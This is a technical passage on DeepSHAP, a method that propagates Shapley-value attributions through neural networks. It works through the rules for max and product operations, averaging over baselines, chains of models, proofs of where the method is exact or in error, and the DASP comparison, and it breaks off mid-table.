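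In one of their examples, three men together earn a dollar for each question the highest scorer answers correctly. They answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The formula gives the highest scorer $5/3 + 5/6 + 1/2 = 3$ dollars, the second $4/3 + 4/6 = 2$, and the third nothing.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) gives a faster method, developed to divide credit among the web pages that a search engine uses when it writes its own answers. The method cuts the range from 0 to the maximum into intervals and shares each interval equally among the inputs that reach it. In the example, two men reach the interval from 0 to 4, so each receives 2. Only the best man reaches the interval from 4 to 5, so he receives 1 more. After sorting the values, the method needs only one pass through them, which reduces the running time to the order of $m \log m$, though the saving hardly matters for a pooling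 window of four units.

Both calculations assume that all inputs have the same baseline value. The algorithm that Lundberg and Lee first submitted made this assumption without stating it, as a reviewer pointed out in the published conference reviews (NIPS, 2017). In the reviewer's counterexample, input $a$ rises from 9 to 10 and input $b$ rises from 0 to 6. Their maximum rises from 9 to 10, and $b$ never affects it because $a$ is always larger, so the correct attributions are 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. The submitted algorithm gave $b$ an attribution of 3. The reviewer later noted that Lundberg and Lee had corrected the issues. Unequal baselines are common in DeepSHAP, because when the baseline is a real photograph, the units in a pooling window usually have different reference activations.

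The same reviewer doubted that the max algorithm could run on a GPU without slowing the backward pass. The reviewer also complained that the paper discussed only two exact solutions in detail, one of which DeepLIFT already had.

The recipe extends to operations that are not on Lundberg and Lee's list, such as a product of two units, $x_1 x_2$, whose Shapley values follow from the two possible orders. If $x_1$ changes first, it contributes $(x_1 - b_1)\,b_2$, and if it changes second, it contributes $(x_1 - b_1)\,x_2$. Averaging these and dividing by $x_1 - b_1$ gives the multiplier $(x_2 + b_2)/2$. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(3,2)$ with a zero baseline, this multiplier gives attributions of 2 and 2, which are the exact Shapley values. Using the gradient of the product gave 4 and 4, although the output changes by only 4.

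### One baseline at a time

Lundberg and Lee derived the mean baseline by assuming a linear model, although deep networks are generally nonlinear. This assumption let them move the average inside the function, from $E[f(x_S; b_{\bar S})]$ to $f(x_S; E[b_{\bar S}])$. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) dropped the assumption in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They run the backward pass once for each background point and average the attributions.

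The justification takes one line of algebra. Write $w_S$ for the weight of the subset $S$ in the Shapley formula, $v_m$ for the marginal value function and $v_b$ for the value function with the single baseline $b$. Then

$$\phi_i(v_m) = \sum_{S} w_S \left[\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}; b) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(x_S; b)\right] = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \sum_{S} w_S \bigl[v_b(S\cup\{i\}) - v_b(S)\bigr] = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\phi_i(v_b),$$

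where $S$ runs over the subsets without feature $i$, and features outside the listed subset take their values from $b$. The only step is to exchange two finite sums, so the equality is exact for any function $f$. It doesn't extend to conditional Shapley values. The proof in the 2019 paper begins with a conditional expectation, but replaces it with a marginal one in the second line.

The equality holds for exact single-baseline values, which DeepSHAP only approximates. Its propagation error for a feature is therefore the average of the errors for the individual baselines. These errors can cancel when they have opposite signs, but if they all have the same sign, using more baselines does not remove them.

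A single mean baseline $\bar b$ gives the same answer for a linear model. There each baseline gives $\beta_i(x_i - b_i)$, and the average over the background is $\beta_i(x_i - \bar b_i)$. For other models, efficiency already shows the difficulty. Attributions from the mean baseline sum to $f(x) - f(\bar b)$, while marginal Shapley values sum to

$$f(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} f(b).$$

The two totals agree for every possible background only if the function's value at an average always equals the average of its values. A continuous function with this property is linear plus a constant. The totals can still agree for a particular background when the network is nonlinear, for example if all the background points lie in a region where the network is linear. The individual attributions can differ even then, because the hybrids between $x$ and the baselines can fall outside that region.

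### The algorithm

A second NIPS reviewer asked Lundberg and Lee for step-by-step instructions, but the paper still lacks them. The steps below explain one output of the network for one input $x$, using the later form of the method, which averages over baselines.

1. Run the network on $x$ and store the activation of every unit.
2. Take one baseline $b$ from the background data, run the network on it, and store the activations as reference activations.
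3. Set the multiplier of the explained output to 1.
4. Go backwards through the network. For each operation, compute a local multiplier from the two stored runs. For a linear function this is the weight, and for an activation function it is $\Delta h/\Delta z$, or the gradient if $\Delta z$ is close to zero. For a maximum it is each input's Shapley value divided by that input's change. Multiply each local multiplier by the multiplier of the operation's output, and add up the results wherever a unit feeds several operations.
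5. Multiply the multiplier of each input feature by $x_i - b_i$ to get its attribution for this baseline.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other baseline and average the attributions.

With $K$ baselines, DeepSHAP takes $K+1$ forward passes and $K$ backward passes. The number of features affects the work per pass but not the number of passes. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, DeepSHAP with 100 baselines needs 101 forward and 100 backward passes, while permutation sampling needs 785 forward passes for a single random order. A backward pass usually takes somewhat more computation than a forward pass, but the difference is small compared with these pass counts.

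Explaining a second output of the same network, such as another class, adds $K$ backward passes but no forward passes. With the reference activations kept in memory, explaining $N$ inputs takes $N+K$ forward passes, but still $NK$ backward passes, because the multipliers depend on both the explained input and the baseline.

DeepSHAP's result contains no sampling noise once the background data are fixed, whereas KernelSHAP's estimates vary from run to run. Repeatability is little evidence of accuracy, however. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe their version as biased and present the bias as a trade-off for speed. They found that 1,000 baselines gave consistent attributions, which shows that the average had stabilized, but it could still be some distance from the marginal Shapley value.

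### The running example

For $f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and the explained input $(2,1)$, the forward pass gives the ReLU argument $z = 2$ and the output $h = 2$. The background data are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

The baseline $(0,0)$ gives $z^0 = -1$ and $h^0 = 0$. The ReLU's argument rises by 3 and its output by 2, so its multiplier is $2/3$. Both weights are 1 and the features changed by 2 and 1, so their attributions are $4/3$ and $2/3$.

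The baseline $(1,1)$ gives $z^0 = 1$ and $h^0 = 1$. The argument and the output both rise by 1, so the multiplier is 1. Only the first feature changed, by 1, so the attributions are $1$ and $0$.

DeepSHAP's result is the average, $(7/6, 1/3)$. The table compares it with the exact values and with the two readings of the 2017 equations.

| Computation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marginal Shapley values | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
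| Rescale for each baseline, then average | 1.17 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Rescale with the mean baseline (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Components solved relative to the whole background | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.5 |

DeepSHAP gives the correct total but moves $1/12$ of a point from the first feature to the second. The whole error comes from the baseline $(0,0)$, for which the exact values are $(1.5, 0.5)$. Rescale evaluates the ReLU only at the arguments $-1$ and $2$, and spreads the rise in output evenly over the interval between them. The exact calculation also uses the ReLU at 1, where only the first feature has changed from its baseline value, and at 0, where only the second has. The ReLU is still zero at 0, so changing the second feature alone does not raise the output.

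The attributions $(1.5, 0.5)$ are the exact Shapley values for the baseline $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the wrong total comes from using the mean as the baseline, not from the propagation.

The last row follows the literal reading, with averages of activations in the denominators. The ReLU's output is 1.5 above its background mean and its argument is 2 above the corresponding mean, so the multiplier is 0.75. The total is right here, but for an explained input such as $(1,0)$, the ReLU's argument would equal its background mean of 0, and the multiplier would require division by zero.

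### Why solving each component exactly is not enough

DeepSHAP solves the example's one linear function and one ReLU exactly, but the error arises because it solves them separately. Chen, Lundberg and Lee define a $K$-partition approximation, where $K$ now stands for a number of groups. Their definition covers this case and suggests how to reduce the error. The approximation divides a unit's inputs into $K$ groups, computes each group's exact Shapley value for the linear function and the activation function together, and divides the group's credit among its members in proportion to their weighted changes.

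Rescale puts all inputs into one group, and RevealCancel uses two. In the running example, two groups with one feature each would give the exact values, but RevealCancel puts both features into the same group because both contribute positively to the unit. More groups bring the result for a single unit closer to its exact Shapley values, but the unit's activation function must be evaluated for every combination of groups. $K$ groups have $2^K$ combinations, so a unit with thousands of inputs can't have a group for each. Even if it could, the chain rule between layers would still be an approximation.

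### Chains of different models

The chain rule can be applied to any components that each have an attribution method satisfying efficiency, so the components don't have to be layers of a network. Chen, Lundberg and Lee's generalized rescale rule uses this to explain a series of models, where each feeds the next, such as a network that extracts features from an image and decision trees that classify them.

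Let $h_1, \dots, h_k$ be the models in order, and let $f_i(x)$ be the output after the first $i$ of them. For each model, $\hat\phi(h_i)$ is a matrix with a row for every input of $h_i$ and a column for every output. Each entry is the contribution of one input to the change in one output between the baseline run and the explained run. The recursion starts at the last model and works backwards:

$$\psi^k = \hat\phi(h_k), \qquad \psi^i = \hat\phi(h_i)\,\bigl[\psi^{i+1} \oslash (f_i(x) - f_i(b))\bigr].$$

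The vector $\psi^{i+1}$ contains the attributions of the outputs of $h_i$, which are the inputs of the next model. The symbol $\oslash$ denotes entrywise division, which turns the attributions into multipliers. The matrix then distributes them over the inputs of $h_i$, and $\psi^1$ contains the attributions of the original features. Each step preserves efficiency because the entries in each column of the matrix sum to the change that the rule divided by.

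By convention, the quotient is 0 when an output doesn't change. This leaves the total intact, but if two features' effects on an intermediate output cancel, neither feature gets any credit through that output.

For the individual models, Chen, Lundberg and Lee use Rescale for networks, Interventional TreeSHAP for trees and the exact formula for linear models. If every model in the chain is linear, the recursion multiplies their weight matrices and gives exact marginal Shapley values. In their 2019 paper, they also suggest using slower but possibly more accurate methods for single components.

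This example shows how the rule works and where it goes wrong. Suppose the unit from the running example produces a credit score $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. A bank's decision tree returns 6 if $s$ is above 1 and the applicant has a job ($x_3 = 1$), and 0 otherwise. The applicant's inputs are $(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (2,1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0,0)$, so from the baseline to the applicant, the score rises from 0 to 2 and the tree's output rises from 0 to 6.

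The tree's output changes only when both the score and the job change, so TreeSHAP gives each of them 3. The score changed by 2, so its multiplier is $3/2 = 1.5$. Rescale had divided the change in the score into $4/3$ and $2/3$ between the two features behind it, and multiplying these by 1.5 gives the features 2 and 1. The attributions are $(2, 1, 3)$ and sum to 6.

The exact Shapley values are $(2,2,2)$. Without $x_2$ the score reaches only 1, which does not exceed the threshold, so the tree's output depends on all three features equally. The job's attribution is too high because the tree's explanation counts the whole score as one participant, and $x_2$ receives too little because Rescale does not account for the tree's threshold.

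The generalized rescale rule nevertheless makes it possible to explain a chain of models owned by different firms, which sampling methods can't easily do. Chen, Lundberg and Lee simulated this with data on applications for home equity loans. A set of trees produced a fraud score, a neural network produced a credit score, and a second set of trees, representing the bank's model, combined the two scores with further features. KernelSHAP would have to query the whole chain. With the rescale rule, the bank explains its own model and sends each score's attribution to the firm that produced the score, and that firm divides the attribution among its own features. No firm has to reveal its model, but all of them must use the same baselines. They must also exchange a separate attribution for each baseline rather than an average, because the divisor $f_i(x) - f_i(b)$ depends on the baseline.

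A model followed by a transformation of its output is also a chain. For example, once the correct label is known, the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its prediction is) depends only on its output. To explain the loss, DeepSHAP multiplies each of the output's attributions by the change in loss divided by the change in output. The same step converts attributions for log-odds into attributions for a probability.

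Chen, Lundberg and Lee add a rule for groups of features, such as genes that belong to a common biological pathway. If the groups don't overlap and cover all features, a group's attribution is the sum over its members. If they overlap, the sums count some features twice. A residual group then collects the features that belong to no group, and a common factor restores the total:

$$\phi_{G} = \phi^0_{G} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \phi_i}{\sum_{G'} \phi^0_{G'}}.$$

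Here $\phi^0_G$ is the plain sum for group $G$, and the denominator is the total of these sums over all groups. The published formula inverts this fraction, which would not restore the total.

### Which computation the name refers to

The method in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper is a different computation from the one most people now call DeepSHAP. In 2022, Chen, Lundberg and Lee wrote that the earlier paper had only "briefly and informally introduced" DeepSHAP, which made it hard for readers to tell how it differed from DeepLIFT. They define the original method as the Rescale rule with a mean baseline.

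That definition doesn't fit the original experiment very well. To support Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee used handwritten digits to compare an old version of DeepLIFT with a new one, which had changes meant to bring it closer to Shapley values. Those changes were RevealCancel, and the 2019 paper describes their purpose the same way. Some later papers therefore present DeepSHAP as a form of DeepLIFT with RevealCancel, while others use the name for Rescale averaged over background data.

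The 2019 paper kept the name for the version with many baselines and allowed either rule, though most of its experiments used Rescale. The preprint of *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) used "DeepSHAP" for the whole method, including chains of models. The 2022 journal version calls this method G-DeepSHAP, for "generalized", and uses "DeepSHAP" only for the original with its mean baseline. Both versions cite an experiment by Schwab and Karlen on images of digits and everyday objects, but the preprint credits the good result to DeepSHAP and the journal version credits it to G-DeepSHAP.

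The new name did not catch on widely, and "DeepSHAP" without further explanation now usually means running Rescale once per baseline and averaging the results. Readers of an older result have to check which baseline and rule produced it. In the running example, changing only the baseline changes the first feature's attribution from 1.17 to 1.5.

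## What can be proved about DeepSHAP's accuracy

Simple proofs show that DeepSHAP's attributions always have the right total and that, for some networks, each attribution is exact. For other networks, running Rescale once per baseline departs from the marginal Shapley values in two known ways, but the theory gives no useful limit on how large the resulting error can be.

### Networks for which DeepSHAP is exact

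If every operation in a network is linear, the multipliers are the weights. The chain rule then multiplies the weight matrices together and gives the exact Shapley values for each baseline, and therefore for the average over baselines.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* claims the same for chains of separate linear models, but overlooks the case where an intermediate output is the same for the baseline and the input. Suppose the first model computes $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the second multiplies $h$ by 3. Then $h$ is 0 at both the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$. The generalized rescale rule divides by the change in $h$ and sets the resulting $0/0$ to 0, so both features get 0, although their Shapley values are 3 and $-3$. DeepSHAP on a single network avoids this problem because it uses the weights of linear layers directly and doesn't divide by the change in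 $h$.

Other attribution methods are also exact on linear models, so this property does little to distinguish DeepSHAP. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* proves it for gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion, all with a zero baseline. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output.

DeepSHAP is also exact in two nonlinear cases. In the first, every ReLU is either on for all hybrids of the explained input and the baseline or off for all of them, so the network is linear on all the points that enter the Shapley formula. In the second, the network has a separate subnetwork for each feature and only adds up their outputs, so DeepSHAP must attribute each subnetwork's change in output to its only feature. An error therefore requires a unit that combines several features and whose slope varies among the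 hybrids.

Most useful networks have many such units. The hardness result of Marzouk and colleagues also implies that no algorithm as fast as DeepSHAP can be exact for all sigmoid networks, unless P equals co-NP.

### The total is always right

Each backward step preserves the total attribution, as in DeepLIFT. By induction from the last component to the first, the attributions of the input features therefore satisfy efficiency, provided that any intermediate output that doesn't change has zero attribution. Rescale and exact single-baseline Shapley values both meet this condition.

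Efficiency is only one equation, however, so it can't determine the 784 attributions for a digit image. Dividing the change in output equally among the pixels would also satisfy it. Efficiency does imply that the propagation errors of all features sum to zero, so if DeepSHAP gives one feature too much credit, it must give others too little.

### One slope for all inputs of a unit

The first source of error already appears in a single unit $h = g(z)$ with $z = c + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Write $a_i = w_i(x_i - b_i)$ for the weighted change of input $i$. When input $i$ switches from its baseline value to its actual value, $z$ moves by $a_i$, and $h$ moves by $a_i$ times the average slope of $g$ over that interval. The interval depends on which inputs have already switched. Averaging over all orders gives

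$$\phi_i = a_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the mean of these slopes. Each input thus has a slope of its own.

Rescale uses the same slope, $\Delta h/\Delta z$, for every input. In the k-partition reading, it puts all the inputs in a single group and spreads the group's credit linearly over them. Chen and colleagues call this linear spreading "clearly an approximation" and accept it because it is fast and preserves efficiency. RevealCancel has two groups and therefore two slopes.

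In the running example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(2,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the ReLU's argument starts at $-1$. If $x_1$ switches before $x_2$, it moves the argument from $-1$ to 1, with an average slope of $1/2$. If it switches after $x_2$, it moves the argument from 0 to 2, with slope 1. The average over the two orders is $3/4$, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $2 \cdot 3/4 = 1.5$. Similarly, $x_2$ moves the argument from $-1$ to 0, with slope 0, if it switches first, and from 1 to 2, with slope 1, if it switches second. Its average slope is $1/2$ and its Shapley value is 0.5. Rescale uses a slope of $2/3$ for both features, which is too low for $x_1$ and too high for $x_2$.

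RevealCancel makes the same error, because its cutoff of zero puts both features in one group. The k-partition definition also allows other cutoffs, and here any cutoff between 1 and 2 would separate the weighted changes of 2 and 1 and give the exact values. However, a cutoff that works for one unit and input may fail for another.

The direction of the error depends on the unit's threshold. The table replaces the 1 in the running example with a threshold $t$ and keeps the same input and baseline.

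| Threshold $t$ | Exact Shapley values | Rescale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| 1.5 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| 2.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.33, 0.17) |

At $t = 1$, Rescale gives the larger input too little credit. At $t = 2$, neither feature can switch the unit on alone, so both deserve equal credit. Rescale still divides the credit in proportion to their size, which gives the larger input too much. At $t = 1.5$, Rescale and the Shapley values agree by coincidence. They always agree when all the weighted changes are equal, since symmetry then requires equal shares.

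In a network with one hidden layer, propagation error comes only from approximating each hidden unit's Shapley values. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, and Shapley values are linear, so computing them exactly for each unit would give exact attributions for the whole network.

### Exact units can form an inexact network

With a second hidden layer, exact solutions for the individual units are no longer enough, because Shapley values do not obey a chain rule in general. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* makes this objection to DeepSHAP. A small extension of the running example illustrates it:

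$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 1\bigr).$$

At $(2,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the inner unit rises from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1. The exact Shapley values for the inner unit are $(1.5, 0.5)$. The outer unit has only one input, so its multiplier is $1/2$, and the chain rule gives $(0.75, 0.25)$ for the network. But the network computes the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, so its exact Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

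The multiplier of $1/2$ gives equal weight to every increase in the inner unit, but the output changes only as the unit rises from 1 to 2. If the first feature switches first, it raises the unit from 0 to 1, and the second feature then raises it from 1 to 2, which produces the whole effect. If the second feature switches first, the unit stays at 0, and the first feature then raises it from 0 to 2 and produces the whole effect. Each feature therefore produces the whole effect in one of the two orders. The inner unit's Shapley values measure how much each feature raises the unit on average, but not which part of the rise it supplies.

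Rescale gives $(0.67, 0.33)$ for this network, which is closer to the correct answer than the result with exact units. Its error in the inner unit happens to offset part of the error from the chain rule. So a more accurate rule for single units, such as one with more groups, doesn't guarantee better attributions for a deep network.

Sundararajan and colleagues also blame the chain rule, which they say holds for gradients but not for the "discrete gradients" that DeepLIFT uses. Their formula for this is wrong. It states that $\Delta f/\Delta g$ differs from $(\Delta f/\Delta h)(\Delta h/\Delta g)$, but $\Delta h$ cancels, so the two are equal. DeepLIFT's multipliers combine correctly in a chain of functions with one input each. The rule fails when a unit has several inputs and the algorithm has to divide a change among them.

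### What more background data can and cannot fix

The background data are usually a sample from a larger population, such as all training examples, and this adds a second kind of error. Let $D_b$ be DeepSHAP's attribution of some feature for baseline $b$, $\phi(b)$ the exact Shapley value for the same baseline, and $\phi^*$ the average of $\phi(b)$ over the whole population. With $K$ baselines,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_b D_b - \phi^* = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_b \bigl[D_b - \phi(b)\bigr]}_{\text{propagation error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_b \phi(b) - \phi^*}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

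The sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ if the baselines are independent random draws. As $K$ grows, the propagation error converges to its average over the population, which is generally not zero.

Suppose that in the running example half the population is at $(0,0)$ and half at $(1,1)$. The first feature's exact value is 1.5 for one baseline and 1 for the other, so the typical sampling error with $K$ baselines is $0.25/\sqrt{K}$. The propagation error is $-1/6$ for the first baseline and 0 for the second, or about $-0.083$ on average. With 9 baselines the two errors are about the same size. With 100 baselines the sampling error falls to 0.025, while the propagation error stays near 0.083.

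Repeating DeepSHAP with a new sample of baselines gives a rough estimate of the sampling error but does not reveal the average propagation error. Detecting that error requires exact Shapley values, or good estimates from a method such as KernelSHAP, for the same baselines. If the user wants to compare the explained input with one particular set of examples, that set is the whole population, so there is no sampling error and any error is propagation error.

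### What the uniqueness theorem supports

Lundberg and Lee justified DeepSHAP with their uniqueness theorem, by which only Shapley values satisfy efficiency, missingness and consistency. DeepLIFT already satisfied the first two, so they adapted it to approximate Shapley values. The theorem is a reason to aim for Shapley values, but an approximation doesn't inherit their properties. By the same theorem, a method that satisfies efficiency and missingness but departs from the Shapley values must violate consistency for some pair of models. Lundberg and Lee make this argument against LIME, an earlier method that fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, but the argument applies equally to DeepSHAP.

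Rescale violates consistency on two networks from the earlier examples, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, both evaluated at $(2,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. In both networks, switching the second feature from its baseline value to its input value adds 0 to the output if it switches first and 1 if it switches second, so consistency requires it to have the same attribution in both. Its Shapley value is 0.5 in each network, but Rescale gives it 0.67 in the first and 1 in the second.

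A violation of consistency may be too small to matter. Suppose consistency requires a feature to get at least as much credit in one model as in another. If every attribution is within $\epsilon$ of the Shapley value, the feature's credit can fall short by at most $2\epsilon$. So the theorem can support DeepSHAP indirectly, but only if the propagation error is known to be small.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* acknowledges that DeepSHAP may violate desirable axioms. The paper recommends it for debugging models and for finding scientific leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, it suggests running a method with axiomatic guarantees to completion or using an inherently interpretable model.

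### Same function, different attributions

Networks $A$ and $B$ from Sundararajan and colleagues violate consistency in a more striking way, because they compute the same function:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

For the input $(3,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the output is 0 with neither feature present, 2 with only the first, 0 with only the second, and 1 with both. The exact Shapley values are therefore $\phi_1 = (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5$ and $\phi_2 = (0 - 1)/2 = -0.5$.

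Rescale's result of $(1.5, -0.5)$ for network $A$ is therefore exact, while its result of $(2, -1)$ for network $B$ is off by 0.5 for each feature.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance and DeepLIFT among those that don't. Despite its name, DeepSHAP doesn't satisfy it either. Exact Shapley values satisfy it, as do estimates that only query the model.

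Reordering the units of a layer does not change Rescale's attributions. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change them either, because the unit's multiplier and the products of weights along each connection stay the same. Networks $A$ and $B$ differ by more than these changes, because the constant $-1$ acts after the first hidden layer in $A$ and inside it in $B$. The example proves that such differences can change the attributions, but it does not show how often training produces them.

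### Dependence on later layers

An explanation should depend on all the layers that produce a prediction, but many methods that modify backpropagation fail this requirement. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight families of such methods and found that only DeepLIFT's explanations depended properly on the later layers.

Their theory explains the failure for methods that pass back only positive contributions. Each backward step in such a method multiplies a vector of scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The output layer's scores can then change the heat map's scale but not its pattern. One such method, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, produced practically the same heat map for "Persian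 cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

DeepLIFT avoids this because its linear rule keeps the signs of the weights, so positive and negative contributions can turn into each other during backpropagation. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed in the same way as the other methods.

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on a small image classifier and on two large ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the heat maps changed. In another, they explained a random class instead of the correct one. The failing methods gave nearly identical maps for both classes, with structural similarity scores close to 1, the score for identical images. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. They also sent pairs of random vectors backwards through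 the networks. With most methods, the two vectors came out pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that is equivalent to gradient × input in these networks.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* cites this result in favour of DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLIFT's backward rules. The inference is reasonable, although the tests used DeepLIFT with a single reference, whereas DeepSHAP averages over background data. But the requirement is weak, since gradient × input also meets it and yet assigns zero to both features in the saturated network that motivated DeepLIFT.

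### The missing error bound

Neither Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper nor its extensions by Chen, Lundberg and Lee give a bound on the propagation error. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly, but a stable explanation can still be far from the Shapley values. The bound also assumes that the explanation varies smoothly with the input. Rescale violates this assumption for the minimum of two inputs, because the credit jumps from one feature to the other at a tie.

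Any bound on DeepSHAP's error must depend on the network's weights, not just on its outputs. A network that computes $c(A - B)$ for some constant $c$ outputs 0 for every input, so all its Shapley values are 0. Rescale's attributions for a weighted sum of subnetworks are the same weighted sum of the subnetworks' attributions, so at $(3,1)$ it gives $(-0.5c, 0.5c)$. Increasing $c$ makes this error arbitrarily large without changing the function.

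An attribution can also have the wrong sign. If the network computes $A - B + 0.1x_1$, the first feature's Shapley value at $(3,1)$ is 0.3, but Rescale gives it $-0.2$. Rescale also gives 0.5 to the second feature, which has no effect on the output.

A bound that uses the weights is easy to derive for networks of linear layers and ReLUs, but it is very loose. Let $p$ run over all paths from feature $i$ to the output, and let $W_p$ be the product of the weights along a path. For one baseline, the exact value and Rescale's result are

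$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\sum_p W_p\,\alpha_p, \qquad D_i = (x_i - b_i)\sum_p W_p\,\mu_p.$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the share of feature $i$'s move from $b_i$ to $x_i$ during which every ReLU on the path is on, averaged over all orders of switching the features. The factor $\mu_p$ is the product of Rescale's multipliers for the same ReLUs. Both lie between 0 and 1, so

$$|D_i - \phi_i| \le |x_i - b_i| \sum_p |W_p|.$$

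A network with three hidden layers of 100 units has a million paths from each feature to the output. The bound adds up the absolute weights of these paths, although positive and negative paths can cancel in the network. Assigning zero to every feature satisfies the same bound, so the bound doesn't show that DeepSHAP is better than no explanation.

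## Measured error against exact Shapley values

Since theory sets no useful limit on DeepSHAP's error, researchers have to measure it. They compute exact Shapley values for some inputs, run DeepSHAP on the same inputs with the same baselines, and compare the results. Any difference is propagation error. But exact values are only available for small problems, so these tests either use small networks or replace the exact values with estimates from very long sampling runs.

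Ancona, Öztireli and Gross published a broad test of this kind in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019), two years after the SHAP paper. They knew of no thorough earlier test on deep networks. They ran theirs to evaluate their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP).

### How DASP works

DASP sorts the subsets in the Shapley formula by size. In a random order of $n$ features, feature $i$ is equally likely to have $0, 1, \dots$ or $n-1$ features before it, so its Shapley value is

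$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_k\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_k\bigl[v(S)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ averages over all subsets $S$ of $k$ other features. This formula is still exact. Sampling methods estimate the averages by running the network on many random subsets. DASP instead runs the network on a summary of all subsets of size $k$ at once, in which each unit has a mean and a variance instead of a single activation.

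Take a unit in the first layer and a baseline of zero. Each of the $M = n-1$ other features adds some amount to the unit's argument if it is present. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of these $M$ amounts. The total that $k$ random features add then has mean $k\mu$ and variance

$$k\sigma^2\,\frac{M-k}{M-1}.$$

The fraction is there because no feature can appear twice. When $k = M$, every feature is present, so the variance is zero. With many features, the total is approximately normal.

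DASP then passes means and variances through the later layers. A linear layer applies its weights to the means and its squared weights to the variances. For a ReLU whose argument is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the mean output is

$$m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\Phi'(m/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Similar formulas exist for the output's variance and for max pooling. DASP treats each result as normal again before passing it on. It makes two such runs for each size $k$, one with feature $i$ added and one without it, and the difference between the two mean outputs is the feature's contribution at that size.

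A small example shows why the variance matters. Suppose a ReLU's argument is $-1$ when no feature is present, and two other features would add 0 and 2. If one of the two, chosen at random, is present, the argument is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, so the ReLU's true mean output is 0.5. Passing on only the mean argument, 0, would give an output of 0. DASP also uses the variance, 1, and gets $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. The remaining error arises because a normal distribution is a poor approximation to two equally likely values, and it should shrink when many features feed the unit.

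DASP also treats the units within a layer as independent, although they depend on the same features, so like Rescale it is an approximation with no error bound. But Rescale evaluates each unit only with all features absent and with all features present, while DASP also accounts for the subsets in between.

DASP takes much more computation than DeepLIFT, which needs two forward passes and one backward pass. With $n$ input features, using every subset size requires about $n^2$ network evaluations. DASP can instead use $K$ evenly spaced sizes, which reduces the number to about $Kn$. Each evaluation takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary one because it carries both means and variances. For 784 pixels and ten sizes, the total is equivalent to almost 16,000 ordinary evaluations.

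### Three networks, one zero baseline

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross compared DASP with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT under both of its rules, occlusion, permutation sampling and KernelSHAP. All methods used a baseline of zero.

| Task | Network | Features | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice measurements | Fully connected | 18 | Exact, from all 262,144 subsets, for 100 test inputs |
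| Finding short patterns in DNA | Two convolutional layers, average pooling, one fully connected layer | 200 | About 800,000 sampling iterations for each of 50 inputs |
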